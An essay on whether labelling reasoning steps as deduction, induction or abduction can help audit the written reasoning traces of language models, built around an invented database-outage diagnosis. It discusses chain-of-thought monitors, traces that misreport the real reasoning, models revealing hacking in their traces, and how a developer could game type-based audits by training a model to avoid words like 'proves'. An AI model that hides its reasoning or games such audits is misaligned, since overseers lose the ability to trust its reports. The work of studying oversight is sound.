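# Whether deduction, induction and abduction can serve to audit AI reasoning

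## What labelling inferences is supposed to do for an auditor

Deduction, induction and abduction are the three types of inference that philosophers usually recognise. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) developed this division in his work on the logic of science. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of AI researchers proposed using it to check the reasoning that language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now commonly write out before they answer. An auditor would label each step as deduction, induction or abduction. The division would therefore have to cover every step a model writes, not just the few clear examples of each type that a textbook needs.

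### Reasoning traces and their readers

The text that a model writes on the way to an answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes this formally. The model receives an input context C, which holds the conversation so far, the task and any other material, then produces a trace R = (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) and a final answer A. In many recent models, a pair of special markers separates R from A. Each Rᵢ in that paper is one sentence. Sentences are easy to count but often the wrong size for labelling by type, because an inference needs at least one premise and a conclusion, which may take up three sentences or half of one. For an audit, then, a step is a move from some statements (the premises) to another (the conclusion), however many sentences it fills.

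Oversight means that people, or tools they direct, check whether an AI system's reasoning and conduct are acceptable. Overseers audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate after an incident, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says they look for mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says a second AI system typically reads the trace.

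*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for an overseer to read the trace rather than only watch what the system does. First, in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it. Models have sometimes revealed their misbehaviour in the trace with phrases as plain as "Let's hack". *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the trace outperform monitors that see only actions.

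The case for labelling inferences rests on traces that contain bad steps in fluent prose but no bad intent. An auditor can spot a phrase that reveals bad intent without a theory of inference. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, describe a trace that starts with a guess about why something fails, moves on to what "follows" from it, and ends with a claim about similar cases, without marking where the type of inference changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCHE*, call the ordinary chain of thought an "untyped narrative" and want every step labelled with its type. *Theorem-of-Thought* (2025) uses a separate solver for each type.

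### One trace with all three types

Suppose an online shop stops taking orders in the middle of the night, and its engineers ask a model why. The example is invented, but the kind of task is not: Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran six models through 48,000 simulated failures of cloud software and catalogued 16 common failures in their reasoning. The model looking into the shop's outage writes:

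> Step 1. A checkout request succeeds only after the orders database has responded to it. The database sent no responses between 02:10 and 02:40. So a request that a customer sent at 02:15 had not succeeded by 02:30. Step 2. The nightly backup started at 02:10 on each of the previous 30 nights. So it started at 02:10 last night. Step 3. The database stopped responding at 02:10, and its log shows no errors. A backup that locked the tables, blocking access to the data while it copied them, would explain both. A failed disk would explain why the database stopped responding, but not why the log shows no errors. So the backup probably locked the tables.

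Step 1 is a deduction because its premises are presented as guaranteeing the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how to define deduction exactly, and Shanahan (2022), in *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, asks whether deductive and inductive arguments can be coherently distinguished at all.

Step 2 is an induction. In the narrow sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), an induction infers further cases or a generalisation only from observed cases or frequencies.

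Step 3 is an abduction, which is reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it. Specifically, it is inference to the best explanation, because the model accepts the hypothesis about the backup on the grounds that it explains the evidence better than the rival does. If the model had written only "Maybe the backup locked the tables; look at the lock log", the step would have been hypothesis generation, the older sense of "abduction", in which the reasoner proposes a candidate worth testing without yet accepting it.

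An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Step 1 is valid, but a valid inference can have false premises. If the database did answer the customer's request at 02:20, a premise is false and the conclusion may well be false too. An inference is ampliative when its conclusion goes beyond what its premises contain. Steps 2 and 3 are ampliative because step 2 goes from thirty punctual nights to a thirty-first, and step 3 goes from an unresponsive database with a clean log to a locked table.

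The difference shows when new information comes in. Suppose the engineers learn that a colleague began rebuilding the tables at 02:09. This weakens step 3 without showing that any of its premises is false, because the rebuild may be a better explanation than the backup. New information can undermine step 1 only by showing that one of its premises is false.

Labelling an inference a "deduction" means that its premises are presented as guaranteeing its conclusion, whether or not they do. A model's output can present a guarantee that doesn't hold, and this is one of the faults an audit ought to catch. If "deduction" meant "valid inference", an auditor could not classify such an inference as a faulty deduction.

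### The argument for auditing by type

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every step belongs to exactly one of the three types.
2. The type settles which standard the step must meet.
3. Competent labellers can agree on the type from the written trace.
4. The written trace reflects the reasoning behind the answer closely enough for the audit.

If all four hold, an auditor can label each step, judge it by the standard for that type of inference, and treat the result as a finding about the system.

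The auditor needs each step to have **exactly one type**, because a step with no type would go unaudited, and a step with two might pass one standard and fail the other, with no way to decide which result counts. Real traces challenge this premise because they include sentences like "Let me look at the database first", which contain no inference. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of explanatory reasoning in language models, includes instructions for a much simpler labelling task. A step gets 1 if it goes from evidence towards an explanation and 0 if it starts from a guess and defends it. Even this scheme needs a value of 0.5 for steps that do both, steps whose direction the labeller cannot tell, and restatements, setup and bookkeeping.

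Restricting the premise to steps that infer something seems right, but the auditor then first has to separate inferences from everything else, and labellers can disagree about that too. Steps that mix types are harder to handle. Peirce allowed that a piece of reasoning may combine types, and Li, Liu and colleagues quote him on this at the head of their paper. They have a model insert intermediate statements until each step has a single type. An auditor who did this to a trace would be labelling some steps that the audited model never wrote.

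**An inference's type determines the standard for judging it.** A label saves the auditor work only if this premise holds, because the auditor can then run the test for that type instead of working out from scratch what would make the step a good one. For step 1, the auditor looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. For step 2, the auditor asks how many nights the model looked at and whether last night was like the others. For step 3, the auditor asks which rival explanations the model considered and how they compare.

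A wrong label therefore leads an auditor to misjudge the inference. Here is a shorter version of step 3: "If the backup locks the tables, the database falls silent. The database fell silent. So the backup locked the tables." An auditor who labels this a deduction will reject it for affirming the consequent, a textbook fallacy, but one who labels it an abduction will find a reasonable start that lacks a comparison with rival explanations.

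People who build reasoning systems offer some support for the premise. *Graph of States* (2026) contrasts explanatory tasks with a puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to make 24. A solver left with 7 and 9 can tell at once that the attempt has failed, whereas half-finished explanations stay ambiguous. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a step's type as what determines how the software verifies it. The software recalculates a COMPUTE step and can call on a language model to audit a DEDUCE step. But Zhong and colleagues designed their types for this purpose, so their system shows only that some set of types can determine how to check a step, not that Peirce's three do.

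Competent labellers need to assign the same type to the same inference. If they don't, the outcome of the audit depends on who carried it out, and a developer could choose a lenient labeller. But a trace often leaves out what determines the type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes abduction from induction by its appeal to explanation, which may be implicit. In step 2, the model may have relied on the thirty nights alone, or it may have reasoned that a scheduler explains the thirty nights and would have run again. The words fit both readings. "Competent" also needs an independent definition, because the premise that competent labellers agree is empty if a competent labeller is just one who gives the expected label.

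**The trace reflects the reasoning.** The first three premises concern a text, and only this one connects the text to the system that wrote it. This connection is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which a written trace reflects what produced the answer. If the outage trace isn't faithful enough, it could be a sensible diagnosis that the model wrote after settling on the backup for an unrelated reason, such as the engineer's question mentioning backups. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete but argue that they are still useful.

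Which text the auditor gets also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw trace from a provider's summary of it and from an explanation written for users, and warns that a summary may remove hedges and backtracking. That would seriously impair labelling by type, because words like "probably" and "would explain" mark step 3 as an abduction, and without them it could pass for a deduction.

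The trend is also discouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

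How much faithfulness is "enough for the audit" depends on what the auditor wants to know. An engineer who only wants to know whether the backup caused the outage can check the argument on its merits, as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how it was found. But an engineer deciding whether to rely on the model during the next outage needs to know that the model actually uses the kind of reasoning its written argument shows.

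Even if all four premises hold, the auditor has only a standard for each step and still needs the knowledge to apply it. Li, Ma and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some program code, another model's analysis of it, and the reference answer. The analysis claimed that null characters in a piece of text would make the program reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this claim, but human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop reading at the same null character. A correct label for the type of inference would not have helped a juror who missed how the functions handle null characters.

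### Three jobs for a label

How strictly the premises have to hold depends on what the labels are for.

The least demanding use of labels is to describe what a model did. *Step-Tagging* (2025) had a language model suggest names for the kinds of step in sampled traces, which its researchers merged by hand into 13 or 14 types, such as restating the problem, substitution and verification. They acknowledge that the scheme may not be the best one, but found it consistent enough to train classifiers on. Peirce's types could be used in a similar way, and might show that a model spent most of a diagnosis proposing explanations and very little of it comparing them. Rough labels are enough for this, even with an "other" category. Occasional mistakes hardly affect the description unless they are all biased in the same direction, and the types need not set a standard for judging each step.

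Finding faulty steps is harder, because each label has to be right on its own. A labeller who is right 95% of the time will mislabel, on average, two steps in a trace of forty. If the errors are independent, the whole trace will be labelled correctly only about one time in eight. Some errors are worse than others. An auditor who mistakes an induction for an abduction still knows that the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true, but one who mistakes an abduction for a deduction either rejects a decent diagnosis for not being a proof or, if the wording is confident enough, accepts it as a proof.

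Labels could also help an auditor decide how far to trust a conclusion, and this is the use where labelling errors matter most. Gilda and Gilda cap the reliability of a claim at 35% if it is a conjecture that comes from abduction, 75% once it has passed a deductive check, and 100% once it has passed an inductive test. A conclusion can then be no more reliable than its weakest support, so a single label may determine the result. If the claim about the backup is changed from a conjecture to deductively checked, the ceiling on the diagnosis rises from 35% to 75%, even though the evidence about the outage is the same.

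Deduction has a lower ceiling than induction, even though it is the type that offers a guarantee, because Gilda and Gilda use the words for stages of testing. In their protocol, "deduction" means checking a hypothesis against established knowledge, and "induction" means trying it out on data. Their labels record how much testing a claim has survived, whereas the labels on the outage trace record how a step's premises support its conclusion. Step 2 is an induction in the trace's sense, but nobody has tested its conclusion by looking up when last night's backup began, so the label doesn't qualify it for the 100% ceiling.

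## Telling deductive from non-deductive reasoning

The boundary around deduction is disputed, though it ought to be the sharpest of the three because logicians have worked out deduction in the most detail. Goddu (2002), in *The 'Most Important and Fundamental' Distinction in Logic*, counted at least 20 versions of the distinction between deductive and inductive arguments. Shanahan surveyed the main proposals, found problems with each, and called the matter "considerably more problematic than commonly recognized". In most of this literature "inductive" includes abduction, so the dispute is only about where deduction stops.

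Bowles (1994), in *The Deductive/Inductive Distinction*, sets three requirements for a definition, and an auditor needs all three. The definition should put every argument on exactly one side, allow good and bad arguments on both sides, and help people evaluate arguments. Four criteria for drawing the distinction have had serious support: an argument's logical form, whether its premises entail its conclusion, what is claimed in it, and what the arguer intends.

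### Logical form

For Aristotle, a deduction was a syllogism, such as "All animals are mortal; all humans are animals; so all humans are mortal". An induction went from particular premises to a universal conclusion. Many textbooks give a cruder version, in which deduction goes from the general to the particular and induction goes the other way. The textbook version of deduction fits step 1 of the outage trace quite well, because the model applies a rule about all checkout requests to one customer's request.

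It fails almost everywhere else. The syllogism about humans has a general conclusion. Step 2 goes from thirty particular nights to another particular night, so it would count as neither deduction nor induction. *On 'Deduction' and the Inductive/Deductive Distinction* gives a valid argument that goes from "some" to "all": if General Motors makes some Buicks, then it makes all of them; it makes some; so it makes all of them.

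A more careful version sorts arguments by family, counting syllogisms and mathematical arguments as deductive and analogies and causal arguments as non-deductive. This helps an auditor, who can recognise algebra as algebra even when it contains a mistake. But some arguments have the form of one family and support their conclusions in the way the other does. Bowles borrows an example from Sherlock Holmes. All murderers of Enoch Drebber are over six feet tall, have small feet for their height, wore square-toed boots and smoked Trichinopoly cigars, among other things. All suspects named Jefferson Hope fit the same description. So all suspects named Jefferson Hope are murderers of Drebber. A labeller who goes by form would record this invalid syllogism as a failed deduction, although a detective would consider it strong evidence.

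### Actual entailment

The second criterion is how strongly the premises support the conclusion, regardless of the argument's form. In *The Great Divide*, Govier (2018) takes her example from Wesley Salmon's textbook *Logic*. Salmon defines an argument as deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and if the premises already contain, at least implicitly, all the information in the conclusion. An argument is inductive if true premises would make the conclusion probable but not certain, and the conclusion adds information. When the first condition for deduction holds, the premises entail the conclusion and the inference is valid. This criterion clearly separates step 1 from step 2 without requiring anyone to guess what the model meant.

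Failed deductions are hard to classify. *On 'Deduction'* gives a simple example: Spot is a dog or a cat; he is a dog; so he isn't a cat. Logicians read "or" as allowing both, so the form is invalid. The argument looks like a deduction that went wrong, but Salmon's definition makes "deductive" mean the same as "valid", so it can't be a deduction. Vorobej (1992), in *Defining Deduction*, found several textbooks that define "deductive argument" and "valid argument" separately without noticing that the two definitions are equivalent. OpenStax's *Types of Inferences*, which teaches students to sort inferences into the same three types, describes deductions as inferences that "can guarantee the truth of their conclusions", which leaves the status of a failed one unclear.

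An auditor who followed Salmon would find a 0% failure rate for deduction in every model. Suppose a trace contains ten attempted proofs, three of them with errors. The auditor would record seven deductions, all valid, so the failure rate would be 0% instead of 30%. A failed proof would count as an induction if its premises still gave its conclusion enough support, and otherwise it would have no type. The auditor would also have to check whether a step is valid before labelling it, and so could not use the label to decide which check to run.

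One fix is to call every invalid argument "inductive". Every argument then has a type, but this puts failed proofs in the same class as opinion polls and medical diagnoses, and it still means that no deductive argument can be invalid.

### What the argument claims

The definition in Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, which Govier thinks is the most widely accepted, avoids this problem. In a deductive argument, the conclusion "is claimed to follow from its premises with absolute necessity". In an inductive argument, the conclusion is claimed to follow only with some degree of probability, which depends on what else is true. The working definition used for the outage trace is a version of Copi's, in which a deduction presents its premises as guaranteeing its conclusion.

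It works well when the wording is explicit. Suppose the short version of step 3, which affirms the consequent, had ended "This proves that the backup locked the tables." "Proves" means that the premises guarantee the conclusion. They don't, so the auditor can record a failed deduction.

Perry Weddle, a critic of the distinction between deductive and non-deductive arguments, objected that people, not arguments, make claims. James Freeman replied in the Informal Logic Newsletter with an imaginary sheet of paper on which is written that the moon is a lifeless rock, and that it therefore "must be the case that mice have hearts". A reader can see that the text claims a necessary connection, and that the claim is false, without knowing who wrote it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label a machine's output as deductive or non-deductive.

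Freeman also noticed that a word like "must" or "likely" can do two different jobs. It can describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion, or it can be part of the conclusion. With ∴ for "therefore" and L for "it is likely that", the two readings are:

- L(∴) C: the premises make C likely.
- ∴ L C: the premises support the conclusion that C is likely.

Step 3 of the outage trace ends "So the backup probably locked the tables." If "probably" describes how well the premises support the conclusion, the support is presented as less than a guarantee, so the step is not a deduction. If "probably" is part of the conclusion, the conclusion that a lock was probable may be presented as following with certainty, which would make the step a deduction. The wording fits both readings, and Bowles thinks that the right one depends on the argument at hand, which is true but gives a labeller little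 guidance.

Copi's own exercises show how often an argument's wording fails to settle whether it is deductive. Govier discusses one in which the philosopher Étienne Gilson argues that since man is essentially rational, the constant recurrence of metaphysics "must have its explanation in the very structure of reason itself". The "must" could signal a deduction, or it could work as it does in "you must be tired after all that hiking". Gilson does seem to be proposing an explanation, which would make the argument an abduction, so the ambiguity of "must" leaves it unclear which of the three types applies.

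Another of Copi's exercises uses Adam Smith's argument that a gardener who cultivates his own garden is landlord, farmer and labourer at once, and should therefore receive the rent, the profit and the wages. Copi classifies this as deductive because Smith appeals to principles of equity and not to experience. But that isn't the criterion Copi gave his students, since his definition doesn't mention experience. Govier points out that someone could apply a principle of equity hesitantly or with complete assurance, so the appeal to equity doesn't show how strong Smith claimed his argument was.

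Govier explains these cases by saying that most people who give reasons have never thought about the difference between entailing a conclusion and making it probable, so they make no claim about it, even implicitly. Even strong wording may not show which they mean. When the economist John Kenneth Galbraith writes that there is "obviously something odd" about a certain explanation of poverty, he shows that he is confident of his conclusion, but not whether he thinks his premises entail it. Bowles answers that English has plenty of words for marking the difference, such as "proves", "suggests" and "makes the probability 0.7". Those words can help a labeller only if the writer has used them.

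Step 1 of the outage trace introduces its conclusion with "So" and has no words to indicate how strong the inference is meant to be. It reads as a deduction mostly because its conclusion does follow, which means that the labeller has gone back to Salmon's criterion without saying so. This does no harm when the step is valid, but an auditor most needs to identify invalid steps that were meant as proofs. If such a step has only a "so", the labeller can recognise it only when the subject makes clear that a proof was intended, as algebra does.

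### What the arguer intends

In 1980 the philosopher Samuel Fohr proposed classifying arguments by what the arguer intends. On his definition, which Johnson quotes and criticises in *Deductively-Inductively*, an argument is deductive if the arguer intends the premises to necessitate the conclusion, and inductive if he intends them only to make it probable. A mathematician who sets out to prove a theorem therefore gives a deductive argument even if the proof contains a mistake. When the wording is unclear, Fohr advises asking the arguer.

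Sometimes asking the arguer what they intended would not help. In *Deductive and Inductive*, Hitchcock imagines telling his wife she should help him paint the kitchen because she promised to. He wants to convince her, but he may have no intention about how strongly the promise supports the conclusion. Hitchcock suspects that a great many real arguments are like this.

In other cases the arguer has an intention, but it reflects temperament or a lack of training in logic. In *More on Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, Govier gives the example of someone arguing that the Quebec politician René Lévesque will either lose the next election or win it and call another referendum. The arguer adds that Lévesque won't lose, because Quebecers are fond of him, and concludes that there will "in all likelihood" be another referendum. The conclusion follows necessarily from the premises, but an arguer without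 training in logic may hedge it only because the first premise is uncertain. Fohr would have to call this argument inductive, and Salmon deductive. Hitchcock thinks that anyone assessing an argument should discount a timid reasoner's hesitation and a bold reasoner's exaggeration.

Vorobej's is probably the best defence of a psychological criterion. He replaces intention with belief, so that an argument is deductive if and only if its author believes that the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. People can hold beliefs without thinking about them at the time, so the kitchen argument may have a type after all. If the husband would insist that his wife ought to help even if she broke her leg, Vorobej thinks it may be fair to say that he gave a deductive argument, because he treats a promise as guaranteeing an obligation. Vorobej accepts that this won't always work. He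 calls an argument "embryonic" if its author believes only that the premises give some support to the conclusion, and such arguments are neither deductive nor inductive.

These criteria are hard to apply to a language model. If an auditor asks the model what it intended, the answer is more generated text, which the auditor must also check for faithfulness. The model may also have had no intention. Goddu imagines a much simpler program that prints random English sentences in threes, with the word "Conclusion" before the last. One output might have the premises that George is human and that every human has a nose, and the conclusion that George has a nose. Neither the program nor its programmer claims that the conclusion follows, yet the output is an argument, and plainly a good one. A language model is very different from this program, and some people would say that it has beliefs. But a labeller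 who used Fohr's or Vorobej's criterion would have to settle whether it does before labelling any of its steps.

Vorobej's question about the broken leg seems the most promising part to carry over, because it is about behaviour. An auditor could run the outage diagnosis again with the added fact that a colleague began rebuilding the tables at 02:09, and see whether the model still attributes the outage to the backup. If the model kept its conclusion whatever the auditor added, it would be behaving like someone who took the premises as a guarantee. But it might also just be insensitive to new evidence, and the auditor couldn't tell which from this test. The test also requires access to the model and repeated runs, whereas the argument for auditing by type was that people could read the labels off the written trace.

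Johnson draws a different lesson from Fohr's proposal and would apply the labels to acts of arguing, not to arguments. His reason is that two people can give the same argument while only one of them takes the premises to necessitate the conclusion. He therefore holds that no argument is itself deductive, though a person can argue deductively. For an auditor, this would mean that the same step could be a deduction in one trace and an induction in another, even when the text is identical.

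Blair and Johnson (1980), who edited the newsletter that carried most of this debate, remarked that none of the participants seemed to have changed position much.

### Unstated premises

All four criteria assume that the labeller knows what the premises are. People and models leave premises out all the time, and the choice of what to put back can change the label. Take a compressed version of the diagnosis:

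> The backup started at 02:10, just as the database stopped responding. So the backup locked the tables.

This is weak as it stands, since the timing could be a coincidence. There are at least two natural ways to fill it out.

| Added premise | Do the premises now guarantee the conclusion? | What is left for the auditor to question |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | The jump from timing to cause |
| "Whenever a backup starts just as a database stops responding, the backup has locked the tables." | Yes | The added premise, which is almost certainly false |
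| "Usually, when a backup starts just as a database stops responding, the backup has locked the tables." | No | How often this happens, and whether last night was typical |

The model wrote neither "whenever" nor "usually". A labeller who goes by entailment would call the argument a deduction if it contained "whenever", which would make it valid, and an induction if it contained "usually".

Any inference from P to C becomes valid if the premise "If P, then C" is added. Govier therefore denies that the possibility of reconstructing an argument as valid shows that the arguer claimed the premises guarantee the conclusion. If it did, every argument would be deductive. Some philosophers defend that thesis, but it would prevent an auditor from using the distinction to sort arguments.

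Bowles shows that choosing the premise the arguer had in mind can be circular for anyone who defines deduction by entailment. Suppose someone says, "The fact that Fido is a dog proves that he has ..." The missing premise might be "All dogs have fleas" or "Most dogs have fleas". The labeller should supply "all" if the argument is deductive and "most" if it isn't, but can't tell whether it is deductive until the premise is in place. Bowles's own criterion avoids the circle here because "proves" signals a guarantee. The circle remains for the compressed diagnosis, which has only "So" in place of "proves".

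Goddu's rule for supplying premises doesn't mention types of argument. If the arguer has made the intended standard explicit, the rule adds the weakest premise that lets the argument meet it. Otherwise, it adds the weakest premise that is consistent with the arguer's other views and lets the argument meet the standard the context requires. The rule is sensible and suits Goddu's aim of no longer labelling arguments, but it doesn't suit an auditor who wants labels. An engineer deciding which log to open first needs only a premise about what usually happens. If the shop wants certainty before it blames the backup software's supplier, the premise has to be about what always happens. Whether the trace is an induction or a deduction would therefore depend on who was reading it.

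Hitchcock rightly points out that adding such a premise produces a different argument. In his example, a forecaster reasons that rain is likely tomorrow because a low-pressure ridge is moving down from the Gulf of Alaska and rain usually follows. Those premises could be true and rain still unlikely if a competing high-pressure ridge is coming from another direction. The argument becomes valid only if someone adds that nothing else will interfere, which the forecaster didn't say. An auditor who adds the missing premise to a trace and then labels the result is partly labelling their own work.

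### Arguments that fit neither class

Govier concedes that hard cases don't by themselves refute a distinction, since most useful distinctions have borderline cases. She objects mainly to the assumption that there is only one way premises can support a conclusion without entailing it. She traces the assumption's appeal to logical positivism, the view that all knowledge comes either from logic and mathematics or from empirical science. If that were true, people would need only deduction and empirical induction to reason.

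She gives two kinds of argument that this leaves out. In a balance-of-considerations argument, which the philosopher Carl Wellman called "conductive", several reasons bear on the conclusion independently and none is likely to be enough alone. The model in the outage might write: "Restoring yesterday's version would bring checkout back within minutes. Waiting customers can't order until then. It would lose forty orders, but the customers can place those again. So the engineers should restore it." An a priori analogy appeals to consistency. For example, the team withdrew a change last month because it slowed checkout by two seconds. This change slows it by just as much, so the team should withdraw this one too.

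Neither of these is meant to be a proof, and Govier argues that "probable" doesn't describe them either. Someone who likens abortion to infanticide gives a reason to think abortion is wrong, but Govier sees little sense in saying that the comparison makes this more probable. She may go too far, since people do say they are fairly confident, or nearly certain, that a decision is right. But even if such confidence counts as a probability, it isn't based on observed frequencies, and the questions an auditor would ask about the sample of nights in step 2 don't apply to the decision to restore.

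Adding abduction as a third type doesn't close this gap, because the reasons for restoring yesterday's version don't explain anything that has happened. If we use "induction" in its narrow sense, the argument for restoring belongs to none of the three types. Such arguments are probably common in the traces of AI agents, which have to decide what to do as well as what is true.

### Bowles's definition

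Bowles claims that his definition makes every argument either deductive or inductive, and none both. He calls premises favourably relevant to a conclusion if they support it, and conclusively so if they entail it. On his definition, an argument is deductive if and only if someone or something attributes conclusive favourable relevance to its premises. Every other argument is inductive.

The word "something" matters for AI because, on this account, a model's output can contain deductions whether or not the model has intentions. Bowles imagines that coloured pebbles on a beach have fallen by chance into a pattern that reads as an argument about Fido, with the words "make it certain that" before the conclusion. Nobody is arguing, but the argument is deductive because the sentence itself attributes conclusive relevance to the premises. If two people offer the same premises for the same conclusion,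 one saying that they make it certain and the other that they make it probable, Bowles counts two arguments, since one may be bad and the other good.

The division works logically, because every argument either includes an attribution of conclusive relevance or doesn't. But any property divides arguments this way, and those that lack it can be a mixed group. Here they include step 2, step 3, the forecast and the decision to restore yesterday's version. Govier had already complained that the broad sense of "inductive" makes the category a "grab-bag", and that we learn virtually nothing about an argument by calling it inductive in this sense. Bowles replies that a negative definition is perfectly proper, and that his inductive arguments do have something in common, since they can all be good without entailing their conclusions. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it gives an auditor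 no test for a step labelled "inductive". The definition also yields only two types, and the argument for auditing needs three. Bowles sets Peirce's classification aside in a note, where he suggests that its "variety and obscurity" probably explain why the debate had neglected it.

The plain "so" is also a problem for Bowles. He considers someone who says "x = 7; therefore, x² = 49". The word "therefore" doesn't indicate how strong the connection is, but the speaker surely has a guarantee in mind, and Bowles classifies arguments by what the arguer has in mind. If pebbles spelled out the same equation, there would be no arguer with a guarantee in mind, so his definition would make it an induction. A labeller who reads a model's algebra must therefore either attribute an unspoken commitment to the model, which brings back the difficulties with Fohr's criterion, or label the algebra as induction.

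His standard for a good argument makes this worse. The link between premises and conclusion is good if its actual strength falls within the range that the argument attributes to it. If the argument attributes only some unspecified amount of support, any amount is enough. "The backup started at 02:10, so it locked the tables" would pass if the timing supported the conclusion even slightly. A developer could improve a model's audit results by training it to avoid "must" and "proves".

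Freeman considered the opposite default, under which an argument is presumed to claim that its premises guarantee its conclusion unless it explicitly signals that it is inductive. Under that rule, step 1 and the equation are both deductions again. But step 2 also introduces its conclusion with only a "So", and on the wording alone the model's reasonable inference from thirty punctual backups would count as a failed proof.

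## The two meanings of abduction

"Abduction" can mean hypothesis generation, which only proposes an explanation, or inference to the best explanation, which accepts one. An auditor who has ruled out deduction and sees that a step offers an explanation will label it "abduction" in either case. Thin evidence is a serious objection to accepting an explanation but not to proposing one, since a proposal is made to be tested. The confusion goes back to Peirce, who worked on abduction for almost fifty years and changed his mind about what it was.

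### Rule, case and result

Peirce's early theory is easiest to follow in his 1878 essay *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, where he calls abduction "hypothesis". He starts from a syllogism with three parts: a rule about a class of things, a case that places something in that class, and a result that follows for that thing. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. The other two types of inference each make a different part the conclusion. Peirce illustrates all three with a bag of beans.

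| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: these beans came from this bag. | Result: these beans are white. |
| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag. Result: these beans are white. | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. |
| Hypothesis (abduction) | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: these beans are white. | Case: these beans came from this bag. |

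In deduction, someone who knows that a bag holds only white beans can infer the colour of a handful without looking at it. In induction, someone takes a handful from a bag whose contents are unknown, sees that every bean is white, and concludes that the rest are white too. For the third inference, hypothesis, Peirce imagines entering a room that contains several bags of beans, with a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds a bag that holds only white beans and infers that the handful came from it. Only the deduction is valid, because the bag in the induction may also contain black beans, and the handful in the hypothesis may have come from somewhere else.

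Peirce's pattern gives an auditor a simple procedure, which is to find the rule, the case and the result and see which of them is the conclusion. This works for the main inference in step 3 of the outage trace. The rule is that a database stops responding when a backup locks its tables, the result is that this database stopped responding, and the conclusion is the case, that a backup had locked its tables. But step 3 also compares the backup with a failed disk, and Peirce's pattern doesn't include rival explanations. Step 2 doesn't fit the pattern either, because it infers one more backup from thirty past ones without stating the rule that the backup starts at 02:10 every night. The auditor would have to add that rule and split the step into an induction that reaches it and a deduction that applies it.

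The bean example also leaves unclear how firmly the reasoner believes the conclusion. Peirce writes that he infers where the handful came from "as a probability, or as a fair guess", which are not the same thing. He calls hypothesis "a weak kind of argument" that often leaves us merely surmising. Yet he also counts Napoleon's existence as a hypothesis, because we infer it from documents and monuments, and nobody merely surmises that Napoleon existed. In 1878, Peirce saw this difference as one of degree. Another of his examples is close to what an investigator would call proof. A torn sheet in a suspect's desk matches every irregularity in the torn edge of an anonymous letter, and Peirce infers that the suspect wrote the letter. Two torn sheets hardly ever fit by accident, so such inferences would seldom mislead anyone.

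### Abduction as the start of an inquiry

Paavola (2004), in *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic*, describes the usual division of Peirce's writings into two periods, which separates them in the 1890s. In the early period abduction is a weak way of supporting a conclusion, and in the later one it is the first stage of an inquiry. The division isn't sharp, because Paavola quotes Peirce writing in 1865 that inquiry must start from hypotheses, and still describing abduction in terms of the syllogism in about 1905. *Charles S. Peirce’s Theory Of Abduction And The Aristotelian Enthymeme From Signs* (2002) cites Ansgar Richter, who sees gradual change instead of two theories. Even so, a labeller would need different instructions for the early account than for the late one.

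In the later theory, we use abduction to propose a hypothesis, deduction to work out what else we should observe if it is true, and induction to check whether we do. Suppose the model looking into the outage proposes that the backup locked the tables. It deduces that, if so, the lock log should have an entry from 02:10. It opens the log, finds the entry, and by induction counts this in favour of the hypothesis. Peirce wrote in *A Neglected Argument* (1908) that "Deduction Explicates; Induction evaluates". He held that neither adds anything positive to the conclusion of an inquiry, and that all of the conclusion's content comes from abduction.

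"Deduction" means much the same in both theories, but the meaning of "induction" changes. Under the later theory, the model's inference from the log entry is an induction, because it tests a prediction. Under the early theory, the same inference is a hypothesis. The rule is that a backup leaves a log entry when it locks tables, the result is the entry, and the conclusion is the case, that a backup locked the tables. Two labellers could therefore both follow Peirce correctly and label the inference differently. Gilda and Gilda's reliability ceilings, in which induction is a stage of testing, are close to the later theory, while the labels on the outage trace are closer to the early one.

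An abduction also has to establish much less in the later theory. "For abduction commits us to nothing," Peirce wrote in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903); it only adds a hypothesis to the list of those to test. He thought the order of testing should depend on economy of money, time, thought and energy. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the reasoner should start with the quick one, even if it looks a good deal less likely. Peirce would turn away a man who said he could make gold out of lead, but only because testing the claim would waste time.

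Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, illustrates this with the astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, whose antenna picked up an unexplained signal in 1964 and 1965. To test whether New York City was the source, they only had to point the antenna at it. Testing whether the pigeons nesting in the antenna were responsible meant removing them and cleaning up after them, and ruling out a recent atomic test took long observation. The signal was radiation left over from the Big Bang, so all three hypotheses were false. New York was still the right one to try first because it was the easiest to test, and an auditor who marked it down as a bad explanation would be faulting the astronomers for a sensible choice.

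### Frankfurt's objection

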